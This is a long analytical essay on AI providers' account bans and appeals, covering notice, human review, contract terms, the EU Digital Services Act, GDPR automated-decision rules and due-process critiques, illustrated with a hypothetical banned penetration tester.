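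The reviewer reads the contract and agrees that it covers the login page, but upholds the ban because it doesn't explain the malware. The tester told the truth and had done nothing wrong with the login page, but the appeal failed because it addressed the wrong accusation. If the four explanations had seemed equally likely, the tester would have had a 25% chance of picking the right one. The tester could have addressed all four, but that would have meant admitting to lending out the API key, which OpenAI lists as a ground for closing an account.

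Now suppose the provider had written: "On 14 May your coding agent opened a file that we identified as malware. Please explain where it came from and why you had it." The tester replies that the client had found the file on its server after a break-in, and attaches the client's report. The reviewer opens the log for that day and sees that the agent read the file without being told to and did nothing with it. The appeal takes a few minutes and probably succeeds.

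A specific reason would also help the provider reject a bad appeal. If the log showed that the tester had asked the agent to hide the malware from antivirus software, the client's report would be no defence. Without a reason, guilty and innocent users can send the same general denial, which does little to help the reviewer tell them apart.

The provider doesn't need to reveal how its classifier works. *Pro 5x* asked only for the policy category, an approximate time and the product involved, and accepted that OpenAI couldn't disclose its detection rules. Even those details might show an attacker which of several attempts the company had noticed, so some cases may need a vaguer notice, though probably not those involving a résumé or a client's malware sample.

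### Other ways to reach the company

A large business customer often has an account manager at the provider who can ask colleagues to look at a case. None of the appeal pages described above offers this option, so it presumably depends on the customer's contract. Individuals and small firms usually have no such contact, and even Belo reported that it could appeal only through a form.

Banned users who post on OpenAI's public forum get mixed results. Employees asked Vetalsmirnov and IneedmyAccountback for their case numbers, looked at the cases and followed up privately. They sent Sungat and the user who posted *Account Deactivated* back to the official form, although both had already appealed and lost. Employees also told users not to post personal information, which makes it harder for them to prove their innocence there.

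People in the EU can reach OpenAI by phone or through the AI chat in its help centre, which OpenAI designates as its contact point for European users. OpenAI doesn't describe either as a way to reopen a final decision, and in Madbaron's case support staff said they had no power to do so.

A banned user can also make a data-access request, which asks a company for the personal data it holds about them. The request may recover conversations that the user can't export. It could in principle also reveal why the account was flagged, but the company may withhold such details. *Pro 5x* recounts its author's difficulty in even making a request. A request doesn't oblige the company to reconsider the ban, so a user who also wants the account back has to pursue that separately.

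Publicity mainly helps users who can attract it, such as Molina and Steinberger, who had followers and stories that reporters wanted to cover. A student with a dozen followers could post the same complaint without anyone at the company seeing it.

### What a working appeal needs

The notice has to name the rule and describe the conduct in enough detail for the user to respond. For a hacking ban, it could give the date, the product and the kind of activity, as in the tester's second appeal. If more detail would help an attacker, the provider could at least say whether the problem was content, location, payment or a link to another account. Users would then know what kind of evidence to send, which would be very different for a recruiter and a VPN user.

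The reviewer has to see the flagged material and enough of its context. Without that, even an independent reviewer can do little, and Appeals Centre Europe reports that the share of its cases in which social networks supply the content has stopped rising. The reviewer should also be able to write back to the user, since a single message may leave a question that one more email would settle. An appeal form that offers only a checkbox gives the user no way to submit a document such as a contract.

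Giving every appeal this much attention would take a lot of staff. At 20 minutes each, the appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would have occupied about 130 full-time employees. Providers could reduce the load by letting software grant the easy appeals while requiring a person to approve each refusal. Fraudsters would try to exploit the automatic approvals, so this approach would be better suited to low-risk cases, such as accounts closed by a known technical fault, than to suspected attacks.

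A deadline prevents an unanswered appeal from becoming a permanent ban by default. Google usually decides appeals over whole accounts within two business days, but that would be ambitious for a case that required evidence from a client. In such cases, the provider could acknowledge the appeal at once, give a date for the decision, and let the user export data and stop payments in the meantime. If there are too few reviewers, a deadline could make things worse, because rejecting appeals is the quickest way to clear a backlog.

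A user who wins an appeal should get back everything they lost in the ban, including their paid plan, credit and conversations. The provider should also remove the strikes that led to the ban. Otherwise, one more false flag might cause the user to lose the account again.

Removing the strikes isn't enough if the classifier keeps making the same mistake. The penetration tester would go back to the same work and soon collect enough false flags to be banned again. The provider could prevent this by recording the tester's authorisation and using the case to retrain or adjust the classifier.

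OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that human raters periodically check its automated systems and help fix their weak areas. It didn't say whether those checks use successful appeals, which would be useful examples of the system's mistakes. But a provider should confirm that the ban was wrong before using an appeal this way. Otherwise, if an attacker won an appeal with a forged contract, the classifier would be trained to ignore attacks.

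## What does the law require when a provider bans a user?

A ban ends the user's contract with the provider. The provider's terms, which users accept when they open an account, set out when the provider may close the account, how much notice it must give and where the user can take a dispute. European law adds some rights that a contract can't remove, while American law adds much less.

### What the contracts allow

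OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to individuals in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI may close an account if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the user broke its rules or that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. It promises to make reasonable efforts to warn users in advance so that they can export their data, unless it reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage, so a suspected hacker will probably get no warning.

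The risk ground is broad because it doesn't require a breach, but a court can still test a ban against the words "reasonably and objectively". If OpenAI closed the recruiter's account over phrases in other people's résumés, as the recruiter believes, a judge could ask whether a reasonable company would have seen abuse in them.

Anthropic's terms for European consumers set a lower bar. They let the company end access without notice if it *believes* the user has materially breached them, which is close to the "suspects" standard in its Usage Policy. Its terms for consumers elsewhere omit the word "materially".

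Businesses get more protection in their contracts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice before terminating for a breach, describe the breach, and let the customer fix it. However, it can suspend the customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users broke the rules. It then only has to make reasonable efforts to send written notice, and it accepts no liability for any resulting loss. If these terms governed Belo's accounts, Belo had no contractual claim for its 15 hours without Claude.

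| Contract | When the provider may cut off access | Limit on compensation | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, European consumers | Reasonable and objective finding of a breach or risk | No fixed cap | Local courts |
| OpenAI, business use of an individual European account | Same | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater; no lost profits | San Francisco courts, under California law |
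| Anthropic, European consumers | Belief in a material breach | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater | Irish or local courts |
| Anthropic, consumers elsewhere | Belief in any breach | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | San Francisco courts |
| Anthropic, businesses | Suspension on reasonable belief; termination for breach after 30 days' notice | 12 months' fees; nothing for a suspension | Arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco |

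Under the caps, most claims would cost more to pursue than the user could recover. A subscriber outside Europe who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 under Anthropic's terms, even if they lost a client because of the ban. Consumer law may override such limits, and both companies acknowledge this in their European terms.

OpenAI sends most disputes outside Europe to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Users must first complete OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* form. If the two sides can't settle within 60 days, either may start arbitration, though users can opt out of arbitration. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a third-party summary, business customers must also arbitrate and can recover no more than 12 months' fees.

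Many freelancers use an individual subscription for work. OpenAI permits this, but an addendum to its European terms then replaces the user's local law and courts with California's. Anthropic forbids European consumers to use their accounts for any commercial purpose, so a freelancer who does client work on a personal Claude subscription has broken the terms, even if a classifier wrongly flagged the account for hacking. Anthropic could use that breach to defend the ban, even though it wasn't the original reason.

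### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The DSA contains the most detailed rules on bans. Article 17 requires a *statement of reasons* when a hosting service suspends or closes an account because the user provided information that was illegal or broke the service's terms. The statement must include:

- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the provider used automated means to detect the problem or make the decision
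- the law or contract term it relied on, with an explanation of why the information broke it
- how the user can contest the decision.

The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible so that the user can contest the decision effectively. An email that mentions only "Cyber Abuse", like the one log4j reportedly received, would almost certainly fall short. The duty applies only to bans over information that the user provided, so someone banned for a suspicious payment card or an unsupported location may not be entitled to a statement.

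Article 20 adds a right to appeal, but only for users of online platforms. The platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after its decision. It must handle them in a timely and non-arbitrary way, reverse unjustified decisions without undue delay, and give reasons for the outcome. It may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. If Article 20 covers ChatGPT accounts, it would be hard to justify rejecting an appeal within seconds or telling a user, as OpenAI did, that a four-day-old ban was past a 180-day limit.

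The DSA also lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. OpenAI goes further and treats misuse of its appeals process as a breach of its terms, so someone who keeps sending hopeless appeals could give OpenAI a new reason to ban them.

Article 21 lets users take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but don't have to follow the body's decision. Users can also go to court, before or after using such a body.

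Article 15 requires providers to publish yearly reports covering complaints, reversals and the error rates of their automated systems. Platforms must also report their out-of-court disputes under Article 24 and send their statements of reasons to a public database. These rules haven't produced a usable error rate for AI bans, as the company reports discussed earlier show.

A Dutch case shows how a court can enforce Article 17. In October 2023, X limited the visibility of Danny Mekić, a researcher and paying subscriber, after he posted about an EU proposal on child abuse material. X later said its systems had mistakenly linked the post to child sexual exploitation. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X's vague replies hadn't met its duty to give reasons. It also ruled that a contract term letting X restrict access more or less as it pleased was unfair and therefore not binding.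 A European consumer could make a similar argument against a term that lets an AI provider act on belief alone, though Anthropic's clause is narrower than X's because it requires a suspected breach.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by users at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also distributes that information to the public, while an online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. X is clearly an online platform, since its users publish posts for others to read. It's much less clear that the same rules cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

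ChatGPT resembles a hosting service because it keeps conversations so that users can return to them, and a platform because its GPT Store distributes custom versions of ChatGPT made by users. It also searches the web, as a search engine does. These differences matter to a banned user because Article 17 applies to hosting services, while Articles 20 and 21 apply only to platforms. None of the three articles applies to a service merely because it is a search engine.

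The European Commission has so far classified ChatGPT as a search engine. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, its announcement of the designation mentioned earlier, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists the resulting duties as risk assessments, yearly independent audits and a separate compliance department. An auditor might examine wrongful bans as a risk to users' fundamental rights, but none of these duties entitles a banned user to an explanation or a new decision.

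ChatGPT's chat function may remain outside its DSA designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. They see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but consider the question open.

In *Between Search and Platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that search engines should be classified as hosting services, and ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform because it stores users' inputs and custom GPTs. On that view, Article 17 would cover a ban for something a user typed into a chat. A provider could reply that it stores the chat only to generate its own answers, and that the DSA concerns services that carry other people's information. Even if ChatGPT hosts conversations,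 OpenAI could argue that the appeal rights in Article 20 don't cover a private chat, because the chat is never distributed to the public.

OpenAI's own reports help the banned user somewhat. The cover letter to its 2025 report lists the ordinary ChatGPT chat interface among the services covered, separately from search. OpenAI also says there that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. But it doesn't specify which decisions, and its DSA user counts cover only ChatGPT search. A lawyer for a banned user could cite the report as evidence that OpenAI accepts the duty, and OpenAI could answer that it reported more than it had to.

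Anthropic doesn't list the parts of Claude.ai it considers covered by the DSA. It says its enforcement on the covered services includes blocking web addresses in search results and taking action against accounts, so web search is probably covered. A person banned for what they typed into an ordinary Claude conversation has a weaker case than a ChatGPT user, because Anthropic hasn't published anything comparable to OpenAI's list.

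### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies whenever a company handles personal data. Every account contains personal data, so the law applies regardless of what kind of service a chatbot is.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a law authorises it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if it is necessary for a contract with that person. In the last two situations, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. A provider that claims its automated bans are necessary to run the service would therefore still owe the user a human review.

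The harder questions are whether a ban was solely automated and whether its effects were significant enough. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the first in *SCHUFA*, case C-634/21, in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

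The situation differs for an AI provider because its classifier and reviewers belong to the same company, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. If an employee nearly always approves a ban when the classifier gives an account a high score, a court could treat the score as the real decision.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court didn't, because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' involvement was more than symbolic. In a related judgment the same day, the court ordered Ola, another taxi app, to explain how it used drivers' data in automated decisions, including their fraud scores. A provider that defends a ban by saying a human reviewed it may therefore have to prove what that person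 did.

OpenAI's process is hard to classify under this test. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, and listed account termination among its automated actions. But staff typically reviewed the individual violations, so a court would have to decide whether a ban is solely automated when software counts violations that people have confirmed. OpenAI may have changed the process since then.

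How significant a ban is depends on the user. The Uber drivers lost their income. In the second of his two cases, Mekić persuaded the Amsterdam District Court that because he used his X account for work, even a partial restriction affected him significantly. A developer whose job depends on Codex could make a similar case, but a provider would point out that the developer could switch to a competing tool the same day. Someone who used ChatGPT for recipes would probably lose such a case.

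#### The right to an explanation

Article 15 is the legal basis for the data-access requests described in the previous section. The company must normally respond within a month and free of charge, but it can take two more months if the request is complex. If an automated decision falls under Article 22, the person is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be.

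A provider could similarly tell the penetration tester that the account would have stayed open if the coding agent hadn't opened the malware file.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or help people evade detection. The Court of Justice didn't accept trade secrecy as an automatic reason to refuse an explanation. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. This procedure would suit cyber-abuse cases, since a judge could see the detection rule even if the user couldn't.

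#### Proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing how both articles work, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change to Article 22 would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The user would keep the right to human intervention. A change to the rules on access would let companies refuse a request from someone who abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might try to use this against a user who requests their data mainly to fight a ban.

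The European Parliament and the member states must approve these changes before they take effect, so a banned user should check the text in force at the time of the ban. The Commission's proposal left the DSA duties described above in place.

### The United States

The US Constitution's guarantees of due process and free speech restrict the government, not private companies, though American users sometimes complain that a ban violated them. In *Prager University v. Google*, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that YouTube didn't become subject to the First Amendment by opening its service to the public. An AI provider that sells private subscriptions is even less like a government. The guarantees could apply if officials had forced the company to ban a particular person, but none of the cases described earlier involves such a claim.

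A banned American can sue for breach of contract, but must show that the provider broke a promise. That is difficult if the terms allow termination on the provider's belief alone. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms outside Europe, also requires both parties to a contract to act in good faith. A company that banned someone out of spite might violate that duty. A company that honestly relied on a mistaken classifier probably wouldn't, and courts are reluctant to use the duty to override a right the contract expressly grants.

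Consumer-protection law also applies if the provider misled its customers. If a provider promised that a person would review every appeal but software rejected them all, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the promise as deceptive. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but California's unfair competition law allows people who lost money to bring their own claims. These claims would depend on the false promise, so a provider that promises nothing about human review avoids them.

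Providers may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims about content supplied by others. In 2021, a California appeals court relied on it in *Murphy v. Twitter* to reject contract and consumer claims by a journalist whom Twitter had permanently banned. The court treated the ban as a publisher's decision about whose content to carry. In 2024, a federal appeals court read the law more narrowly in *Calise v. Meta*, allowing contract claims over scam advertisements to continue because they rested on Meta's own promises.

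Neither case probably settles the matter for AI services. A person asking Claude to check code isn't publishing anything, so a ban doesn't look much like an editor refusing an article. But providers may never need the immunity, because their termination clauses defeat most claims.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether an AI provider wrongly banned a user. The nearest known case is the California stalking case, but there the judge ordered OpenAI to keep an account locked. Some users may have challenged bans and settled or arbitrated privately, though the low caps on compensation and the cost of a lawyer probably discourage most people from trying.

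### A banned tester in Berlin

Suppose our penetration tester is a freelancer in Berlin who pays €200 a month for ChatGPT and uses Codex to test clients' systems with their written permission. OpenAI closes the account for "cyber abuse" and rejects an appeal within seconds. The tester then loses a contract worth €8,000.

The tester's clearest right is access to their data. Doing paid work on the account doesn't affect this right, because the GDPR protects individuals whether or not they act as consumers. The tester can demand their conversations, the flags recorded against the account, and confirmation of whether the decision was automated. OpenAI may withhold details that would harm other people's rights, but it can't refuse the whole request for that reason. It would be wise to send the request immediately, before the company deletes anything.

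If OpenAI doesn't answer properly, the tester can complain to Berlin's data-protection authority. The Irish authority would probably lead the case because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, and the process could take a long time. The tester can also bring a GDPR claim directly in a German court.

The contract gives the tester a right to appeal and to a decision made reasonably and objectively. The business addendum doesn't remove either right, but it sends contract disputes to San Francisco, which could prevent the tester from relying on a useful German precedent. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down parts of Facebook's terms because they didn't guarantee users notice of a planned account suspension, a reason and a chance to respond. A German consumer could argue that an AI provider owes the same, although the case concerned a social network and the court relied partly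 on users' freedom of expression. The tester, a freelancer, would first have to persuade a court that German law applies despite the addendum.

The tester can arguably demand human review under Article 22, and this is probably the best argument for reopening the case. The lost contract helps show that the ban had a significant effect, and the instant rejection suggests that nobody read the appeal. But OpenAI could defeat the claim by proving that a qualified employee examined the account before the ban. The tester's right to the full explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also depends on whether such a review took place.

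The tester can also demand a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA. OpenAI included the chat interface in its report, which supports this, but no known ruling confirms that the article covers private chats. The tester would find it harder to claim a properly supervised appeal and access to an outside dispute body, because they would have to show that the ban concerned an online platform. They could still ask a certified body whether it accepts the case, which costs little.

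Compensation is uncertain too. The addendum excludes lost profits and would limit a contract claim to €2,400 (12 months' fees), so such a claim wouldn't cover the €8,000. The GDPR provides for damages independently of the contract, but the tester would have to prove that OpenAI violated it and that the violation, not just the ban, caused the loss.

None of these rules require OpenAI to keep the tester's account open during an appeal, disclose its detection rules to the tester, or follow an outside dispute body's decision. A court might order it to restore the account if the ban breached the contract, but no law guarantees anyone continued access to a particular AI service. Even if the tester won completely against Anthropic, the company could still end the subscription with 30 days' notice.

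## Are the due-process criticisms sound?

The law gives banned users few settled rights, so most critics appeal to fairness. Their complaints borrow from *due process*, which requires a government to give a person a reason, hear their side and have someone impartial decide before it takes something from them. One argument for asking the same of companies is that they would wrongly ban fewer people. Another is that a person accused of hacking deserves an answer even if it wouldn't change the outcome.

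No AI Lockout, the student-led campaign, wants clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data after a ban and a way to regain the account. It compares AI tools to public libraries and says it isn't asking providers to drop safety. *Petition Calls for Anthropic to Implement Fair Account Ban Appeals Process*, by gck1, describes a second campaign, which wants Anthropic to review bans manually and restore legitimate accounts. Such complaints combine several claims, some much stronger than others.

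### Users aren't told the rule or the evidence

In *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, a user says they asked OpenAI which term they had broken and got no answer. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a business user says they got no reason for the ban even after formally requesting their data, and that they stopped setting up ChatGPT for customers because of the risk. OpenAI has not confirmed either report.

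In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron examined American government systems that cut off people's health coverage or barred them from flights. She explained that people who don't know the reason for a decision may not appeal, and those who appeal can't answer the case against them. She proposed an *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Building one is expensive, but each notice explaining a decision then costs very little. OpenAI's safety reasoner already assigns flagged content to a category, so part of the record exists.

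The Santa Clara Principles, which human-rights groups launched in 2018 and later revised, set a stricter standard for online platforms. A notice should identify the content, cite the specific clause, explain how the company detected the problem, and remain accessible after the user loses the account. Google is one of twelve large companies that endorsed the principles, but it did so before chatbots had a mass audience. Its endorsement therefore doesn't show that it accepts these duties toward someone it cuts off from Gemini.

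Providers can reply that giving reasons for bans helps abusers adapt. Social networks' security teams make the same argument, according to Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022). Suppose an attacker opens a new account with a different payment card, VPN, writing style and pace of use, and the provider bans it. If the notice mentions only a "violation", the attacker has four possible causes to consider, whereas a notice that mentions "payment" lets the attacker know to get another card.

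The argument for withholding the reason for a ban is weaker when an attacker has 50 accounts, because they can change one thing at a time and learn the cause anyway. A customer with one account can't experiment, so withholding the reason may hurt that customer more than the attacker. But it does slow down a careful criminal group with a few expensive accounts, and the provider may need to stay quiet while it traces the rest of the group.

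A vague notice is therefore justified when the provider has evidence, like scripted sign-ups or an attack tool that several accounts share, that an account belongs to such a group. It isn't justified for a subscriber who has paid for three years and has one account in their own name. Telling that person the date, the product and the kind of activity reveals little that they could use on a large scale. Long-standing customers can be guilty too, and criminals buy or steal old accounts, but that justifies keeping the detection rule secret, not the accusation. New and free users should also be told at least the kind of activity, unless the provider has evidence linking them to such a group.

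Even strong supporters of notice accept exceptions. Citron concedes that national security may outweigh advance notice for people on the American "No Fly" list, but insists on notice in nearly all other cases. The Santa Clara Principles let companies exempt spam, phishing and malware cases from notice if the companies' rules include that exception. This would work badly for AI services, because a provider could treat every "cyber abuse" ban as a malware case and leave penetration testers with no explanation. An exception for AI services should depend on evidence about the account rather than the subject of the conversation.

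### The penalty comes before any hearing

Providers have a good reason to act before holding a hearing, because an attacker could do serious harm while waiting for one. Even governments may sometimes act before a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability payments without a prior hearing, partly because he could have a full one afterwards.

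Suppose a provider needs a day to check a suspicious account. Let *p* be the chance that the account is abusive, *H* the harm an abuser would do that day, and *L* the loss to an innocent user who is locked out. Closing the account for the day does less expected harm than leaving it open if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

When *p* is 50%, the provider should act whenever *H* is larger than *L*. When *p* is 5%, *H* must be more than 19 times *L*. A possible bioweapon easily meets that test, but suspected reselling of access probably doesn't if the account belongs to a company whose staff can't work without it.

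This reasoning supports suspending the account for as long as the check takes. Once the account is suspended, its owner can't use it to do more harm, so urgency is no longer a reason to ignore their evidence, keep their credit or delete their files. Sometimes the provider can block the one dangerous request instead of suspending the account. The criticism is sound when the user never gets a hearing, but demanding one before every interruption would be unreasonable.

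The user banned on 7 June says they had last used Codex a full day earlier. If so, OpenAI may have had time to ask them a question before banning them, although they could have started using Codex again at any moment.

### The company that issued the ban judges the appeal

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company's own Safeguards team investigates appeals. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether the reviewer must have had no part in the ban.

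Providers can answer that only they have the logs, but they could show the logs to someone else and let that person judge the appeal. They can also answer that they lose money when they ban honest customers, but one subscription matters little to a company with millions of users. An employee who restores an attacker's account may be blamed for what the attacker does next, while few people will notice if the employee wrongly rejects an honest user.

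Citron also identifies the problem of *automation bias*, the tendency to presume that a computer is right. She would train reviewers to expect errors and make them explain in detail how far they relied on the system's findings. In the penetration tester's case, the reviewer would have to write that the classifier had found malware and whether the log showed that the tester asked for it, rather than just tick "upheld".

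Under the Santa Clara Principles, a person who wasn't involved in the original decision should hear the appeal, and the user should be able to submit new information. The principles mention independent review only as something that may be important "in the long term". For most bans, a second employee with the full log is probably enough. An outside reviewer is more important when the accusation is as serious as child exploitation, because restoring the account wouldn't undo the harm of a mistake.

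### A ban is too severe for a first or ambiguous flag

Outsiders can rarely test this claim, because users don't know how often their accounts have been flagged, and a ban that seems to follow a first offence may follow many. But the principle is sound. A provider that can block a request, send a warning or restrict one model shouldn't close an account over a single request with several innocent explanations.

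Citron argues that agencies shouldn't automate decisions in which people may plead extenuating circumstances that software can't anticipate. A client's written permission to attack a server is such a circumstance. Under her advice, a classifier could block the tester's request, but a person would have to decide whether to close the account.

If providers had to warn every account before banning it, someone who registers 10,000 fake accounts would get 10,000 first chances, so a provider has good reason to close bulk accounts immediately. Some requests are also dangerous enough that the provider should ban the account after the first one. Neither reason applies to the recruiter who pasted in résumés, if the case happened as described.

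### Help depends on public attention

No AI Lockout says that "a fair appeal should not depend on having an audience." The implied claim that appeals do depend on one is false if taken literally, because Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026 and hardly any of those users can have had press coverage.

But publicity may get someone a faster answer or a second look. OpenAI had told the business user in *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation* that it would not consider any more appeals. After the user posted on the company's forum, an employee promised to have the issue looked into but did not promise to restore the account.

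Ignoring public complaints would be worse, so the remedy is to give private complaints the same second review. Providers could also measure how much posting publicly helps by comparing how often and how quickly they restore similar users who did and didn't post. Until one does, the size of the effect is unknown.

### May a company simply choose its customers?

The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that government interference with moderation violates companies' rights and is likely to have harmful unintended consequences. *Content Moderation*, an essay on a libertarian website, makes a similar argument from property rights, saying that a forum for classic cars can't exist unless its owner can exclude posts about new ones.

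This argument is less convincing for a chatbot. One customer's private conversation doesn't spoil the service for others the way an off-topic post spoils a forum. A provider may have other good reasons to refuse someone, such as the danger to third parties, but those reasons depend on a claim about the person's conduct, which could be wrong. The essay itself expresses scepticism about platforms making legal judgements, because moderation lacks robust adjudication or a right to appeal. A ban for "cyber abuse" comes close to such a judgement.

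A company's freedom to choose its customers supports ending a subscription with notice and a refund, but not keeping unused credit or accusing the user without giving them a chance to respond.

Competition doesn't seem to have produced a large provider with much fairer terms, so users who dislike one provider's terms may gain little by switching. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) compared the consumer terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality or availability. They also made users responsible for the model's outputs, at the risk of losing their accounts, although users can't control how the model works. The study wasn't mainly about ban procedures.

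*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues, contrary to the libertarians, that vulnerable people shouldn't be induced to sign away basic rights in exchange for automated decisions. The argument is strong for courts and welfare but weaker for a chatbot subscription, which most people can replace.

### Would audits do more good than appeals?

Only people who appeal need a hearing, not the holders of all 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in early 2026, many of which probably belonged to bots. Hiring the estimated 130 or so full-time reviewers discussed earlier would be expensive but possible, and software could reduce the cost. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of research, describes models that explain a violation in plain language, take the user's reply and summarise it for a human reviewer. But the summary might omit the decisive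 fact, and fraudsters can use the same models to write thousands of plausible appeals.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek raises a deeper objection in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), arguing that treating moderation as a long series of small trials produces "accountability theatre". She told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that there is no evidence that more notice and more time to argue lead to more accurate decisions. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and at a large enough scale some errors are certain, so a company has to choose which kind it prefers. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) had already described a shift from treating each post as a "trump" to weighing interests across a whole system.

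Appeals also come from only some of the people affected. Douek notes that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, received 20 times as many appeals from people who wanted their own posts restored as from people who wanted someone else's removed. The imbalance must be greater for AI services, because the victim of a scam written with a chatbot doesn't know which account was used and can't appeal against the provider's failure to close it.

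Some of the cases described earlier support Douek. After the mass suspension, OpenAI reported restoring the affected accounts as a group, without waiting for each user to win an appeal. Even if a penetration tester wins an appeal, the same classifier may ban the next tester.

Douek would have companies publish yearly plans that explain their rules, how they enforce them and what might go wrong. She would separate enforcement staff from those responsible for growth or lobbying. She also proposes reviewing all decisions of one kind over a period, which she calls "aggregated claims". A review of every "cyber abuse" ban in one month might reveal that résumés or reverse engineering kept causing mistakes, a pattern no single appeal could show.

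In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) replies that individual decisions are part of the system, and that presenting the two approaches as alternatives threatens protections that scholars and advocates have fought to win for users. Her argument is especially persuasive for AI bans. An auditor won't see the tester's contract unless someone asks for it, and an audit doesn't give anyone an account back. Douek doubts that it is worth reconsidering a Facebook post six months later, when the world has moved on, but a closed AI account may contain years of work that its owner still needs.

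Citron's approach combines the two. *Mathews* also set out a test for how much procedure a person is owed, weighing the likely benefit of a safeguard against its cost. Citron argues that courts apply this test too narrowly to automated systems. Suppose it costs $50,000 to have experts examine a suspicious rule, and a wrongful ban costs the user $500. The examination isn't worthwhile for one user, but if the rule wrongly bans 1,000 people a year, correcting it saves them $500,000 a year. One person's appeal can therefore justify an expensive investigation.

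She would also require agencies to test their software on invented cases written by independent experts, before launch and after every policy change. An AI provider's test cases could include the recruiter's résumés, a client's malware and a thriller writer's villain. The provider would need to keep adding cases and keep some secret, or its developers could tune the system to pass the tests.

| | Citron | Santa Clara Principles | Douek |
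|---|---|---|---|
| **Before bans** | Test the system on independent experts' cases | Automate only with high confidence in accuracy | Publish a yearly enforcement plan |
| **Notice** | Reasons drawn from an audit trail | The content, the clause and how it was detected | Not a priority |
| **Appeals** | Reviewers explain their reliance on the system | A new human reviewer, new evidence and written reasons | Review similar decisions together |
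| **Outside scrutiny** | Public source code, with security exceptions | Detailed figures; outside audits encouraged | Disclosure of where errors cluster; an external regulator |

The demand for public source code is the least suitable of these for an AI provider, because attackers could practise against a published classifier until they found a way past it. Citron accepts an exception when public safety outweighs transparency.

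### How a chatbot differs from a social network

Outsiders can check many moderation decisions on social media because the posts are public and can be compared with the platform's rules. For example, Courthouse News reports that in more than two-thirds of its decisions about hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe found that platforms had left up content that broke their own rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI outputs aren't publicly visible. Using the leading models also usually requires an account, so the company controls who can study them.

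After a ban, the provider may hold the only complete copy of the conversation. No AI Lockout says its founder's father couldn't view or export his old Claude chats, although Anthropic's help page describes an export option for banned consumers. Users can't prove what they asked without the chats, but those who have them can publish a flattering selection, which the provider can't easily correct without revealing private messages.

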